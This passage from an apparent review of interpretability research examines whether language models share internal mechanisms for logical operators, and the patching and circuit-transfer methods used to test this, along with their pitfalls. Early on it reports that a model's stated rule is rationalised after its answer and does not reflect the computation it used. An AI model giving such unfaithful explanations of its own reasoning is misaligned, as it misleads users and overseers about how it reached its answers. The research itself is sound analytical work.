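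The researchers made a second version of each prompt, changing the example labels so that the model labelled the new object differently. They then patched activations from the original run into the altered one. For "not a circle", patching the words that describe the new object restored the original label, mainly in early layers. For "blue or a circle", the sites where patching worked were more spread out. In both cases, patches that changed the label never changed the rule the model stated. If one internal representation of the rule produced both the label and the stated rule, some patches should have changed both.

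These results are preliminary because the researchers ran the patching experiment only once per rule. Two simpler tests support the same conclusion. Giving the model a different object to label changed the rule it stated about 80% of the time, even though both objects should have had the same label. Overwriting the model's label changed the stated rule about 90% of the time. The model seems to produce a rule to fit its latest answer, so its explanation isn't reliable evidence of which operator it used.

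The project also planned to test XOR by comparing two causal models, one that computes it in a single step and one that builds it from AND, OR and NOT. The report marks the results as still to be completed.

### Which parts the operators share

| Study | Operators | Closest check |
|---|---|---|
| Li | AND, OR | 1 |
| Pîslar and colleagues | AND, OR, NOT | 2 and 3, with the operators combined |
| *A Implies B* | OR in two models, AND and OR in a third | 3, in the third model |
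| Chen and colleagues | 11 categories of rule | 1, with the rules combined |
| Zhou and colleagues | NOT | None |
| Al Mofael and colleagues | NOT in five wordings | 1, across wordings only |
| *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* | NOT, OR | None |

The evidence that operators share parts is strongest for the early steps, in which a model finds the relevant statement and moves the facts to where they are used. Chen and colleagues found the same sequence of layers across their rules. The four groups of heads in *A Implies B* also perform steps that any operator would require. Gemma-2-27B has all four groups and solved both "and" and "or" problems.

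The evidence for operator-specific parts is weaker. Heads L23H13 and L23H31 respond to the operator, but they attend to whichever word, "and" or "or", is in the rule. They seem more like a shared mechanism for reading the operator than separate parts for AND and OR. That would fit a model that sends the facts and the operator along separate routes and combines them late. The results don't rule out two separate computations that start from the same facts, because nobody has moved a fact from an "or" problem into an "and" problem in these heads.

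Negation could be different, since Zhou and colleagues found that "not" combines with the concept before the result reaches the end of the prompt. But they studied descriptions of animals and substances, while Pîslar and colleagues studied formulas in a fine-tuned model. No study has compared negation with AND or OR in the same pretrained model on the same kind of prompt.

Apart from the if-then-else rules that Thavarasa and Sukumar tested, none of this work on pretrained models includes a clean version of check 2, and none includes check 4. The main results contain no separate operand test for XOR or IFF. *A Implies B* uses implication only as a rule that the model applies to known facts. The researchers never patch the implication's truth value or ask the model to compute it. The study allows "undetermined" as an answer, but every fact in its prompts is either true or false, so Li's test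 with an Unknown operand has no counterpart in a language model.

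## Tests of whether a located mechanism carries over to new cases

Thavarasa and Sukumar's tests of if-then-else rules come closest to moving an operand between logical tasks in a language model. To follow such a rule, a model has to decide whether a number meets a condition, then turn that truth value into an answer word. Each time the researchers changed the condition or the answer words and repeated the patch, they again found a layer where it changed the answer. But the directions that selected one pair of answer words almost never worked on an unrelated pair. Other studies have moved concepts, arithmetic operations and whole circuits to new cases, and their failures have several different causes.

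### Four prompts that separate the condition from the answer

The base prompt contains the rule described earlier ("dog" for numbers above 5, otherwise "cat"), eight solved examples and a number such as 7, so the answer is "dog". Three source prompts differ from the base prompt in the number, the order of the animals in the rule, or both. The experimenter copies the residual stream at each source prompt's last token into the base run, one layer at a time.

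| Source | Condition | Source's answer | Patched answer if the layer carries the condition | Patched answer if the layer carries the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, number 3 | False | cat | cat | cat |
| Animals swapped, number 7 | True | cat | dog | cat |
| Animals swapped, number 3 | False | dog | cat | dog |

Only the two sources with swapped animals distinguish a layer that holds the condition from one that holds the answer. In Gemma-3-4B with English prompts, the results of patching layers 20 to 22 matched those expected if the layers held the condition. The source with swapped animals and a 7 never changed the answer, while the one with swapped animals and a 3 changed it 97% to 100% of the time. From layer 23 the pattern reversed, and the source with a 7 changed the answer 99% of the time, compared with 0% for the source with a 3.

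The researchers ran the experiment on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala, and 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language passed. At the selected layers, changing only the number flipped the answer 96% to 100% of the time, and swapping only the animals flipped it at most 2% of the time.

These results could mean that the layer holds either a truth value or the number itself. If a patch replaced 7 with 3, applying the base's own rule to 3 would also give "cat". The researchers offer two reasons to doubt that the layer holds the number. Patching the number's position has no effect by layer 20, and a single learned direction at the last token recovers 67% of the difference in scores, compared with 3% for a random direction. But the model could have copied the number to the last token before comparing it with 5, and a single direction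 could encode the number's size.

Thavarasa and Sukumar say that a patch between rules with different thresholds would settle the question, but they didn't run one. A suitable pair would be:

- Base: "greater than 5, output dog, otherwise cat", with the number 2. The answer is "cat".
- Source: "greater than 3, output cat, otherwise dog", with the number 4. The condition is True and the answer is again "cat".

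Patching changes the answer from "cat" to "dog" only if the layer carries the truth value. If the layer carries the number, the base's rule still gives "cat" because 4 is not greater than 5. The answer also stays "cat" if the layer carries the answer word.

### Repeating a patch in a new case

The same study tried five conditions on Gemma-3-4B: greater than 3, greater than 5, greater than 7, membership of the set {2, 3, 5, 7}, and whether a letter is a vowel. Each condition had at least one layer with a flip rate of 100%. However, these runs used only sources that change the condition and the answer together, so a patch that copied the answer word would also have passed. The selected layer was 27 for "greater than 3" and 29 for "greater than 7", both after the point where patches under the original rule began to follow the answer word.

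The evidence on new answer words is better because those experiments used all the sources. The table shows flip rates for Gemma-3-4B.

| Answers | Only the condition changes | Only the mapping changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| block/allow and flag/approve | 99% | 0% | 94% |
| Two-token answers, such as "snow leopard" and "tree frog" | 99% | 2% | 94% |
| Three animals for three ranges of numbers | 100% | 0% | 98% |

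All of these tests repeat the patch within each new case, the weakest of the four cross-operator checks. They show that each rule has a layer where patching works, but two rules could represent True differently at that layer. An experimenter could test whether the representation is shared by patching the truth value from a vowel prompt into a number prompt.

### A routing subspace tied to two words

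To test whether the step from truth value to answer word carries over to new cases, Thavarasa and Sukumar used a version of distributed alignment search to find one, two, four or eight directions that switch the answer between "dog" and "cat". They searched in each model at the layer where the effect of patching starts to follow the answer word, then tested the same directions on new cases without refitting them.

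| Where the directions were tested | Models | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New dog/cat prompts | All three | 1.00 |
| Fox/owl prompts | All three | 0.013 or less |
| Dog/cat prompts in Tamil | Gemma-3-4B | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Dog/cat prompts in Chinese | Gemma-3-4B | 0.99 |

Without the fox/owl test, the perfect score would have looked like evidence of a general routing step. The success in Tamil and Chinese isn't evidence of one either, because the researchers translated the rule but kept the English words "dog" and "cat" as answers. Directions tied to those two words would produce the same result.

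Training on one pair of words might have prevented the search from finding a more general subspace, so the researchers trained on dog/cat and block/allow together in Gemma-3-4B. The resulting subspace scored 1.00 on both pairs but at most 0.009 on fox/owl. On flag/approve it scored between 0.00 and 0.46, depending on the number of directions. The researchers attribute this partial success to "flag" being similar in meaning to "block", and "approve" to "allow".

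The same late components could write every answer, using a different direction for each word, so the failure doesn't show that the model has a separate mechanism for each pair of words. A search for influential attention heads found none dedicated to routing. In Qwen3-8B, the same six heads mattered most whether the source changed the mapping or the condition, and in the other two models, the top heads were nearly the same in both cases.

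The study is also limited because it searched only for linear subspaces with up to eight directions, tested transfer across languages in only one model, and ran each experiment with a single random seed.

### The same heads with a different code

A question's format can matter as much as its words. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied how four Llama and Qwen models represent seven concepts, such as "antonym" and "plural". They presented each concept as English word pairs, French or Spanish word pairs, and multiple-choice questions.

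One study used activation patching to find the attention heads that do most to restore the right answer when the examples in a prompt no longer follow a rule. The sum of those heads' outputs is called a function vector. For the same concept, the function vector from word pairs was nearly at right angles to the one from multiple-choice questions.

The researchers also looked for heads whose outputs do stay similar when the format changes, and summed those outputs to get a concept vector. The two kinds of head hardly overlap, and their top fives have no heads in common in any of the four models.

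To compare them, the researchers added each vector to prompts that mix examples of antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation. These are the largest changes in probability for the word "salty" in Llama-3.1-70B:

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French word pairs | "su", the start of a French word, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
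| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vector carries both the concept and the expected format of the answer. An experimenter who counted only "sweet" as a success could conclude that the transfer had failed, even though the French vector did move the model towards a French antonym.

Opiełka and colleagues then patched individual heads between formats. The effect in the table is the largest average rise in the right answer's probability from patching one head.

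| Source format | Format that receives the patch | Largest effect | Heads in common with the original top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 |
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

Patching mostly identified the same heads in every format and never identified a concept-vector head. Comparing vectors was also a misleading guide to what would transfer. The multiple-choice and English vectors are nearly orthogonal, but patching from multiple choice into English still had a sizeable effect. Either the two vectors share a small component that the model uses, or its later layers can use both encodings.

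Concept vectors had little effect on prompts that didn't already contain the concept. A search for heads that represent an operand identically under AND and OR could similarly find heads that contribute little to the answer.

### Heads that matter but don't move the operation

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether a transfer works when removing a head damages the task, a probe can read the task from the head, and restoring the head repairs the damage. The experiments used 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral on tasks involving arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

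The clock-time task in Qwen shows why the test needs controls. Restoring one head, L0H0, at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then copied the head's activation from a source prompt that adds hours into a base prompt that subtracts them. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when both prompts used the same operation, so the first increase is not evidence that the head carries "add". The patch also raised the scores of answers in impossible formats. Quirke concludes that the patch moved general information about the source prompt. This fits L0H0's position in the first layer, where a head's input contains only the prompt's individual tokens.

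The main results include eight heads or groups of heads that passed the three weaker tests and underwent the transfer test. None passed it cleanly:

- In five cases, the source's answer barely changed or became less likely.
- In three cases, the patch also moved the scores in control conditions.

Quirke ran two positive controls to see whether the method could detect a transfer. Adding a function vector to Qwen raised its success rate from 27% to 80% on prompts that didn't say which comparison to make, but the same vector never worked when the prompt asked for the opposite comparison. In one of three training runs of a small transformer on addition and subtraction, changing the operation worked 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two runs didn't form a representation strong enough to test.

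Neither control shows that the method can detect an operation carried by attention heads when the prompt specifies a different one, which is what the main experiment is meant to do. The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and patched at most five heads at a time. The results show that the three weaker tests don't guarantee transfer, but the operation could still be in other components or spread across more heads.

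### A condition that transfers to a new list

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that patching one head was often too little to change Llama-70B's answer because other heads compensated. Patching 79 heads together, under 2% of the total, usually changed it.

The task is to pick an item from a list. For example, the source prompt asks for the fruit in "Cherry, Knife, Pen", and the base prompt asks for the vehicle in "Peach, Watch, Scooter". The researchers copied the heads' queries, the vectors that determine which positions the heads read from, from the source run into the base run at the last two tokens of the prompt. If the queries encode "is a fruit", the patched run should answer "Peach", which neither unpatched run gives. The patched answer matched this kind of prediction in 86% of 512 cases.

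The score compares only the items in the list and requires no minimum probability, but random heads and function-vector heads still scored close to zero. The transfer worked 80% of the time even when the source list contained no fruit, so the queries can't simply be copying the fruit that the model found.

The researchers located the heads on questions about objects, then used the same heads for other questions:

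| What the question asks about | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% |
| Profession | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| Nationality | 50% |
| Rhyme | 4% |

Telling the model to first recall the relevant facts raised the rate to 63% for nationality and 67% for landmarks. Part of the shortfall therefore came from the limited information available about each item, even though the heads could carry the condition.

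One experiment comes close to testing a logical operator. Adding the queries for "is a fruit" and "is a vehicle" made the model pick the item that was either a fruit or a vehicle 65% of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues call this a disjunction, but no item is both a fruit and a vehicle, so OR and XOR give the same answer. Overlapping categories such as "is red" and "is a fruit" could separate them, because a red apple satisfies OR but not XOR.

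The success disappears if the question comes before the list. The model can then mark each matching item as it reads the list. To test this, the researchers replaced the items' activations with those from a neutral prompt, which removed any marks. Accuracy fell to 46% with the question first and stayed at 96% with the question last. They also added a mark to a wrong item, and the model chose that item.

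This matters for check 2 because a model could process "OR(True, False)" differently from "True OR False". A mechanism found with one order therefore needs to be tested again with the other.

### Testing a whole circuit on another task

An experimenter can also test, without moving an activation, whether the components behind one task are enough for another. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten string operations and found a set of neurons, called a circuit, for each. They then ran each circuit on the other operations, with every neuron outside it fixed at its average activation.

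The operations below copy a string, write it twice (repeat), double its last symbol (echo), exchange its first and last symbols (swap), reverse it, or move its first symbol to the end (shift). The overlap between two circuits is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one.

| Operations | Overlap | Accuracy of the first circuit on the second task | Accuracy of the second circuit on the first task |
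|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and copy | 27% | 90% | 0% |
| Echo and copy | 39% | 83% | 0% |
| Swap and copy | 37% | 65% | 16% |
| Swap and reverse | 42% | 27% | 1% |
| Shift and reverse | 36% | 0% | 0% |

Overlap between circuits predicts transfer poorly here. The repeat and copy circuits share the fewest neurons of any pair in the table, but the repeat circuit copies strings well. Transfer between copy and the other operations also goes mostly one way, as it would if the harder operations included copying as a step. Circuit size may contribute too, since the copy circuit is the smallest of the ten.

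The score also depends on which outputs it includes. The copy circuit, scored by how closely its predicted probabilities match the full network's, gets 0.64 on swap over the whole string but 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols. Similarly, a circuit that could only compute AND would still get half of OR's two-valued truth table right.

A circuit that fails on its own can also contain useful parts. The repeat circuit solves 6% of echo problems and the reverse circuit solves none, but a circuit that combines the neurons of both solves 78%.

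One-way transfer is also common in language models. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two or three names. The circuits worked in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. The researchers suggest that in one-way transfer, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may share some parts. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also found that activations from other sentence templates transferred into the simplest template but not out of it.

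Rai and colleagues also show why a circuit should not be found using a mixture of operators. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found one circuit for addition and another for remembering which object is in which box. Each scored at most 0.12 on the other task, where a score of 1 matches the full model. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Similarly, a circuit found on a mixture of AND and OR problems could score well on both by containing two separate mechanisms.

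Conversely, two circuits can look different but implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the text, using tokens of different frequencies in five models. The circuits' connections differed by frequency, but those found for one frequency also helped with others, and activations were interchangeable between frequencies. The same tests detected a difference in small networks that used separate components for two rules.

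### What was held fixed

| Study | What was moved | What stayed the same | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thavarasa and Sukumar, condition | The full residual stream at one token | The condition and prompt format | The number and the order of the animals | Over 95% in most cases |
| Thavarasa and Sukumar, routing | Up to eight directions | The condition and prompt format | The answer words | At most 1.3% |
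| Opiełka and colleagues | One head at a time | The concept | The prompt format | Large effects, except into multiple choice |
| Quirke | One to five heads | The prompt format and possible answers | The operation | No clean transfer |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | The queries of 79 heads | The type of question | The list and the category | 86% |

The tests of conditions patched more of the network at once than the other tests did, so the results don't establish that models have reusable representations of conditions but not of operations or answers. A fair comparison would patch the same components in both sets of tests, within one model and one prompt format.

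### How to read a failed transfer

Before interpreting a failure, the experimenter should check that the model can solve the new task. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), models that didn't reuse their numeral circuit on problems written in words almost always got those problems wrong. In such cases there may be no working mechanism to find. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), circuits for telling living from non-living things often failed on a new version of the task that the full models could still do, so the models must have used something outside the circuit.

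Suppose a model solves XOR problems, but the directions that carry operand A under AND and OR don't work for XOR. The table lists four explanations and a test for each.

| Explanation | Further test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| XOR uses a different mechanism | Patch the whole site between two XOR prompts, then try other sites | The original site has no effect, but another one does |
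| The same site holds A in a different code | Patch the whole site between two XOR prompts, then fit new directions there | Both patches work |
| The original directions carried the answer | Use a source with the same A as the base but a different answer | The answer changes, although A did not |
| The test was too weak | Patch more components, or something known to transfer | The larger patch works, or the known transfer also fails |

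The list experiment with the question first is the best example of a different mechanism, because the researchers found the marks that the model used instead. Function vectors are closer to the second explanation, and the dog/cat directions are closer to the third. Quirke's results could have several causes, including the fourth explanation.

The search for new XOR directions also needs training pairs that separate A from the verdict. Otherwise, a different mechanism could look like a different encoding.

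If a site's code is reversed between operators, a patch can appear to do nothing. Suppose a site encodes A as +1 for True and −1 for False under AND, but the opposite under implication. The base is "False implies False", so the site holds +1. A source from AND with A = True also supplies +1, so the answer doesn't change. A source with A = False supplies −1, which means True under implication, so the answer changes from True to False. The answer therefore flips only when the source has the same A as the base. At an irrelevant site, neither source would flip it.

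## Ways a patching result can be false

A reversed code can make a site that carries the operand look irrelevant. Patching can also make an irrelevant site look relevant, by flipping answers through a route that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. Sometimes two incompatible accounts of a network both pass every test. Carefully chosen pairs and accurate flip counts don't prevent these errors, so each needs its own control.

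### A direction that wakes a dormant route

Distributed alignment search looks for a direction that changes the answer when patched, so it can find one the network doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their example is a network with one input and three hidden units. Suppose the input is operand A, with False coded as 0 and True as 1. Unit h₁ copies A but isn't connected to the output. Unit h₂ is connected to the output but stays at 0 on every input. Unit h₃ copies A and passes it to the output.

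| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output (2h₂ + h₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, A = False | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source, A = True | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with the source's h₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with the source's value along h₁ + h₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The last row patches the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The base and source differ along this direction only because their h₁ values differ, but the patch spreads that difference over both units. This changes h₂ by 0.5, and the weight of 2 turns that change into the predicted answer. Patching h₁ alone or h₂ alone would not change the output.

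Makelov and colleagues call h₁ "causally disconnected" and h₂ "dormant". Transformers can have many dimensions of both kinds. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on that output.

They looked for the problem using pairs of sentences about Mary and John that differ only in which name comes first. The right answer is "Mary" in both, so a switch to "John" can't come from copying the source's answer. They found one direction in the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. The score in the table is the percentage fall in the margin between the right and wrong names, so at 100% the margin is zero.

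| What the patch replaces | Fall in the margin | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction after a similar split | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the first two rows, patching one direction has a far larger effect than patching the whole layer that contains it, which is a warning sign. The control in the third row removes the part of the direction that the next weights map to zero and patches the rest. Most of the MLP direction's effect disappears, while the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect.

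### The defenders' reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Their replication gave flip rates similar to those in Makelov et al. (70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP), so the dispute is about how to interpret the rates.

They argue that the control would also reject h₃, the unit the toy network uses to compute its output. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the part of the h₃ direction along them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that short vector gives only 20% of the full effect. But the patching formula requires vectors of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length restores the full effect. Wu and colleagues suggest that rescaling would widen the gap, but in this calculation it closes the gap.

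The toy network still doesn't work as a test of the control, because the direction that activates h₂ also keeps its full effect after rescaling. Since the network has a single output, the rescaled part always points along the output weights, and patching along those weights replaces the output itself. The GPT-2 results are better evidence that the control works.

Their second objection is stronger. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they read a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a 50% fall in the margin, although it barely matters. Makelov and colleagues had already defended using the margin in their original paper, arguing that three components with effects this size could together flip the answer. The average margin also started out large, at odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall would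 cut those odds to about 6 to 1. Still, an experimenter who required a flip rate of 60% would have rejected the MLP direction without running another control.

Makelov and colleagues also report such directions for facts, like which city a landmark is in. Wu and colleagues object that this experiment trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction can pass that test by producing one particular answer, so the experiment needs many pairs for training and different pairs for testing.

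*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* observes that the rest of the disagreement depends on the purpose of the experiment. A direction that reliably controls the answer is useful whatever route its effect takes, but a patch that works through h₂ is a false positive if the experiment is meant to show that a site carries operand A in ordinary runs.

### Patched states that the network never reaches

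The patched state (0.5, 0.5, 0) never occurs in an ordinary run of the toy network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that such states are hard to avoid when an experimenter patches only some of a site's neurons. Suppose a site has two neurons, and its natural activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius r centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. With enough patches, some patched state will fall outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

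Three common methods also produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from each other: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching learned subspaces in Alpaca's price-check task.

Copying a whole site from a real source run avoids creating an unfamiliar state within the site, but the site and the bypass can still form a new combination. Li's matched pairs avoid that too, so their flips were guaranteed. An informative patch therefore has to create an unfamiliar state, and the experimenter has to check whether the unfamiliarity caused the result.

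An unusual activation produced by a patch is often harmless. The next weights may multiply the unusual part by zero, or later layers may use only the sign of an activation that the patch moved from 3 to 1. If later layers cancel the disturbance, it doesn't affect a claim about the final answer, but it could mislead someone studying the layers in between.

The paper's harmful example has three neurons, each of which outputs 0 when its input is negative. There are two classes, here called True and False, and the network outputs True if the neurons' outputs add up to more than 0. The patch adds the average difference between True and False states to each False state.

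| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First True state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second True state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either False state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First False state, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second False state, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches flip the answer to True, but the first works through neuron 3, which is inactive in every natural state. As a check, the researchers move each patched state to the nearest mixture of natural True states. The sum falls to 0 and the answer no longer flips.

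This check could also reject a real effect, because the nearest mixture is no more natural than the patched state. That mixture is the midpoint of the two True states, and the network outputs False there even though it outputs True at both ends. Looking for neurons that are active only in patched runs is more direct.

A patch can also look safe in one context and fail in another. Suppose the example is extended so that a third answer is possible and an extra signal arrives from elsewhere in the network. The patched run switches to the third answer once that signal passes 0.75, while an unpatched run doesn't switch until the signal reaches at least 1.25. Testing only with a signal of 0.5 would not reveal this difference. For a logical operator, the experimenter should repeat the patch at every value of the other operand and in more than one prompt format.

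The proposed remedy is to penalise patched activations that are far from natural ones during the search for directions. If a patch should turn "True OR False" into "Unknown OR False", the method compares the patched activations with the average from ordinary "Unknown OR False" runs. On a synthetic task with ten classes, the penalty cut the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99%. In Alpaca, a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering accuracy.

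Directions that kept activations closer to natural ones also worked better on classes left out of the search. But the researchers warn that being closer to natural activations doesn't rule out a hidden route, and their evidence for better results on left-out classes comes only from simple synthetic tasks.

### Routes that hide each other

Redundancy causes the opposite error, in which a real mediator appears to do nothing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle still breaks without one of the rocks, so someone who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither rock broke it.

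For a logical version, suppose B is False and a network outputs True when h₁ + h₂ + B is at least 1. In one network, h₁ and h₂ both copy A. In another, h₂ is a backup that copies A only when h₁ is 0. The table shows the results of patching from a source with the opposite value of A.

| Patched units | Two copies, A from True to False | Two copies, A from False to True | Backup, A from True to False | Backup, A from False to True |
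|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | No change | Flips | No change | Flips |
| h₂ | No change | Flips | No change | No change |
| Both | Flips | Flips | Flips | Flips |

With two copies, reversing the patch is enough to reveal each unit, as the negative interaction term of an OR would suggest. Patching the backup, h₂, by itself has no effect in either direction. When A is True, h₁ is active and h₂ is 0, so patching h₂ from that source transfers nothing. Only the joint patch from True to False shows that h₂ matters.

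The experimenter can also patch h₁ to 0 while holding h₂ at its base value. The answer then flips if h₂ is a backup, because h₂ can't switch on, but stays True if h₁ and h₂ are two copies.

Language models contain backups, including heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the main name-writing heads fail. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had shown the two-copies case in a large language model, where the effects of several components usually add up. If the effects add up, each component's effect is visible in the scores even when the answer doesn't flip.

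Testing every combination is impractical, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small already form 10,296 pairs. Mueller suggests a greedy search, in which the experimenter patches the most effective component, keeps it patched and looks for the next. This fails at the first step if no component has an effect when patched alone. In that case, the experimenter can start with a patch broad enough that it must flip the answer, then remove sites one at a time as long as the answer still flips.

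Mueller also warns against combining two patching results to infer a causal chain. Suppose a network computes AND by counting its True operands in a unit m, and B is False. Changing A from False to True raises m from 0 to 1, and the answer stays False. Patching in m = 2 from a "True AND True" run changes the answer to True. So A affects m, and m affects the answer, but A doesn't affect the answer while B is False. To test the whole path from A to the answer, the experimenter has to set m to the value it takes when A changes, which here is 1.

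### A second path for the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) measured how common alternative routes are when a model recalls a fact. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B answer "German". The researchers let only some layers process Merkel's name and filled in the skipped layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose answer is "English". Using a greedy search, they skipped as many layers as they could while the model still answered "German".

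They then repeated the search but let the path end at a later layer. The results come from 2,000 prompts per model, and path lengths include the initial embedding.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the first path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average last layer of the first path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
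| Average last layer of the second path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

For about a third of the prompts in each model, the early layers of one path also worked with the later layers of the other. A patch on one layer could therefore have no effect even if the model normally relies on that layer.

A narrow patch can also miss the route when later words need information from the earlier layers of a path as well as the finished representation at its end. The researchers put the finished representation from the first path into all later layers and kept the Gates activations everywhere before. Because later words also needed the earlier information, Llama failed to give the right answer for 44.5% of prompts and Qwen for 56.1%.

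Hochman and colleagues note that a greedy search gives only a lower bound on redundancy, and they don't know whether the models use the second paths in ordinary runs. The location of those paths depends partly on the intervention. When the skipped layers held Merkel's most recent state instead of the Gates activations, Llama's second paths ended at layer 17.7 on average. A second path shows what the model can do under patching, so treating it as part of the normal mechanism could be another false positive.

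### Many explanations of one small network

Networks that compute XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each show the ambiguity most clearly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* deleted neurons and connections in every possible way and kept each circuit that still computed XOR. It then labelled each neuron with a logic gate that fitted its activations. One network had 59 circuits and 114,230 complete sets of labels, an average of about 1,900 per circuit.

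The 24 sets listed for one of these circuits show one source of the ambiguity. Each neuron in that circuit's first layer has three levels of activation, depending on how many of its two inputs are True. A low cut-off between 0 and 1 makes the neuron a NAND gate (False only if both inputs are True). A higher cut-off makes the same neuron a NOR gate (True only if both inputs are False).

The other cause is that some combinations never occur. If the first neuron is NAND and the second is NOR, a neuron in the next layer could be an OR gate or a copy of the first neuron:

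| Network inputs | NAND | NOR | OR of the two | Copy of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both False | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One True | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A patch could create the missing combination by taking the first neuron's activation from the "both True" run and the second's from the "both False" run, but the network never reaches this state by itself. The result would show how the next neuron responds to an artificial state, while the two labels describe the same behaviour on ordinary inputs.

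Patching didn't remove the ambiguity either. The researchers tried 56 XOR formulas on the network with 59 circuits, and four matched it perfectly under interchange interventions. They tried two formulas on a second network, and both matched perfectly, with 159 possible placements in total.

The problem was worse in larger networks, with the median number of complete labellings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which is a modest reason to study networks that have learned several operators.

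These counts weaken a claim about the order of the gates more than the claim that a site carries A, because rival formulas can use the same A. The researchers discuss two responses: accepting several explanations if each is good enough for predicting and controlling the network, or requiring a causal reason for everything an explanation leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since a rival may need only one extra neuron. An experimenter can at least list the rivals and report which ones the patches did not distinguish.

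### Searches flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally uses a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the search can use any reversible transformation instead. They proved that any algorithm then matches any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
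- Every layer gives each input a different activation vector.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own group.
- The network solves the task.

The match is possible because patching some of the transformed coordinates can create combinations that no ordinary input produces. An unrestricted transformation can map each such combination to an activation vector that gives the required answer. The transformation then works like a lookup table, which Sutter and colleagues describe as extreme overfitting.

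Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. On the IFF task with two equalities, a flexible transformation reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in a network with random weights. On sentences about who gave what to whom, it reached 100% in randomly initialised Pythia language models of every size tested.

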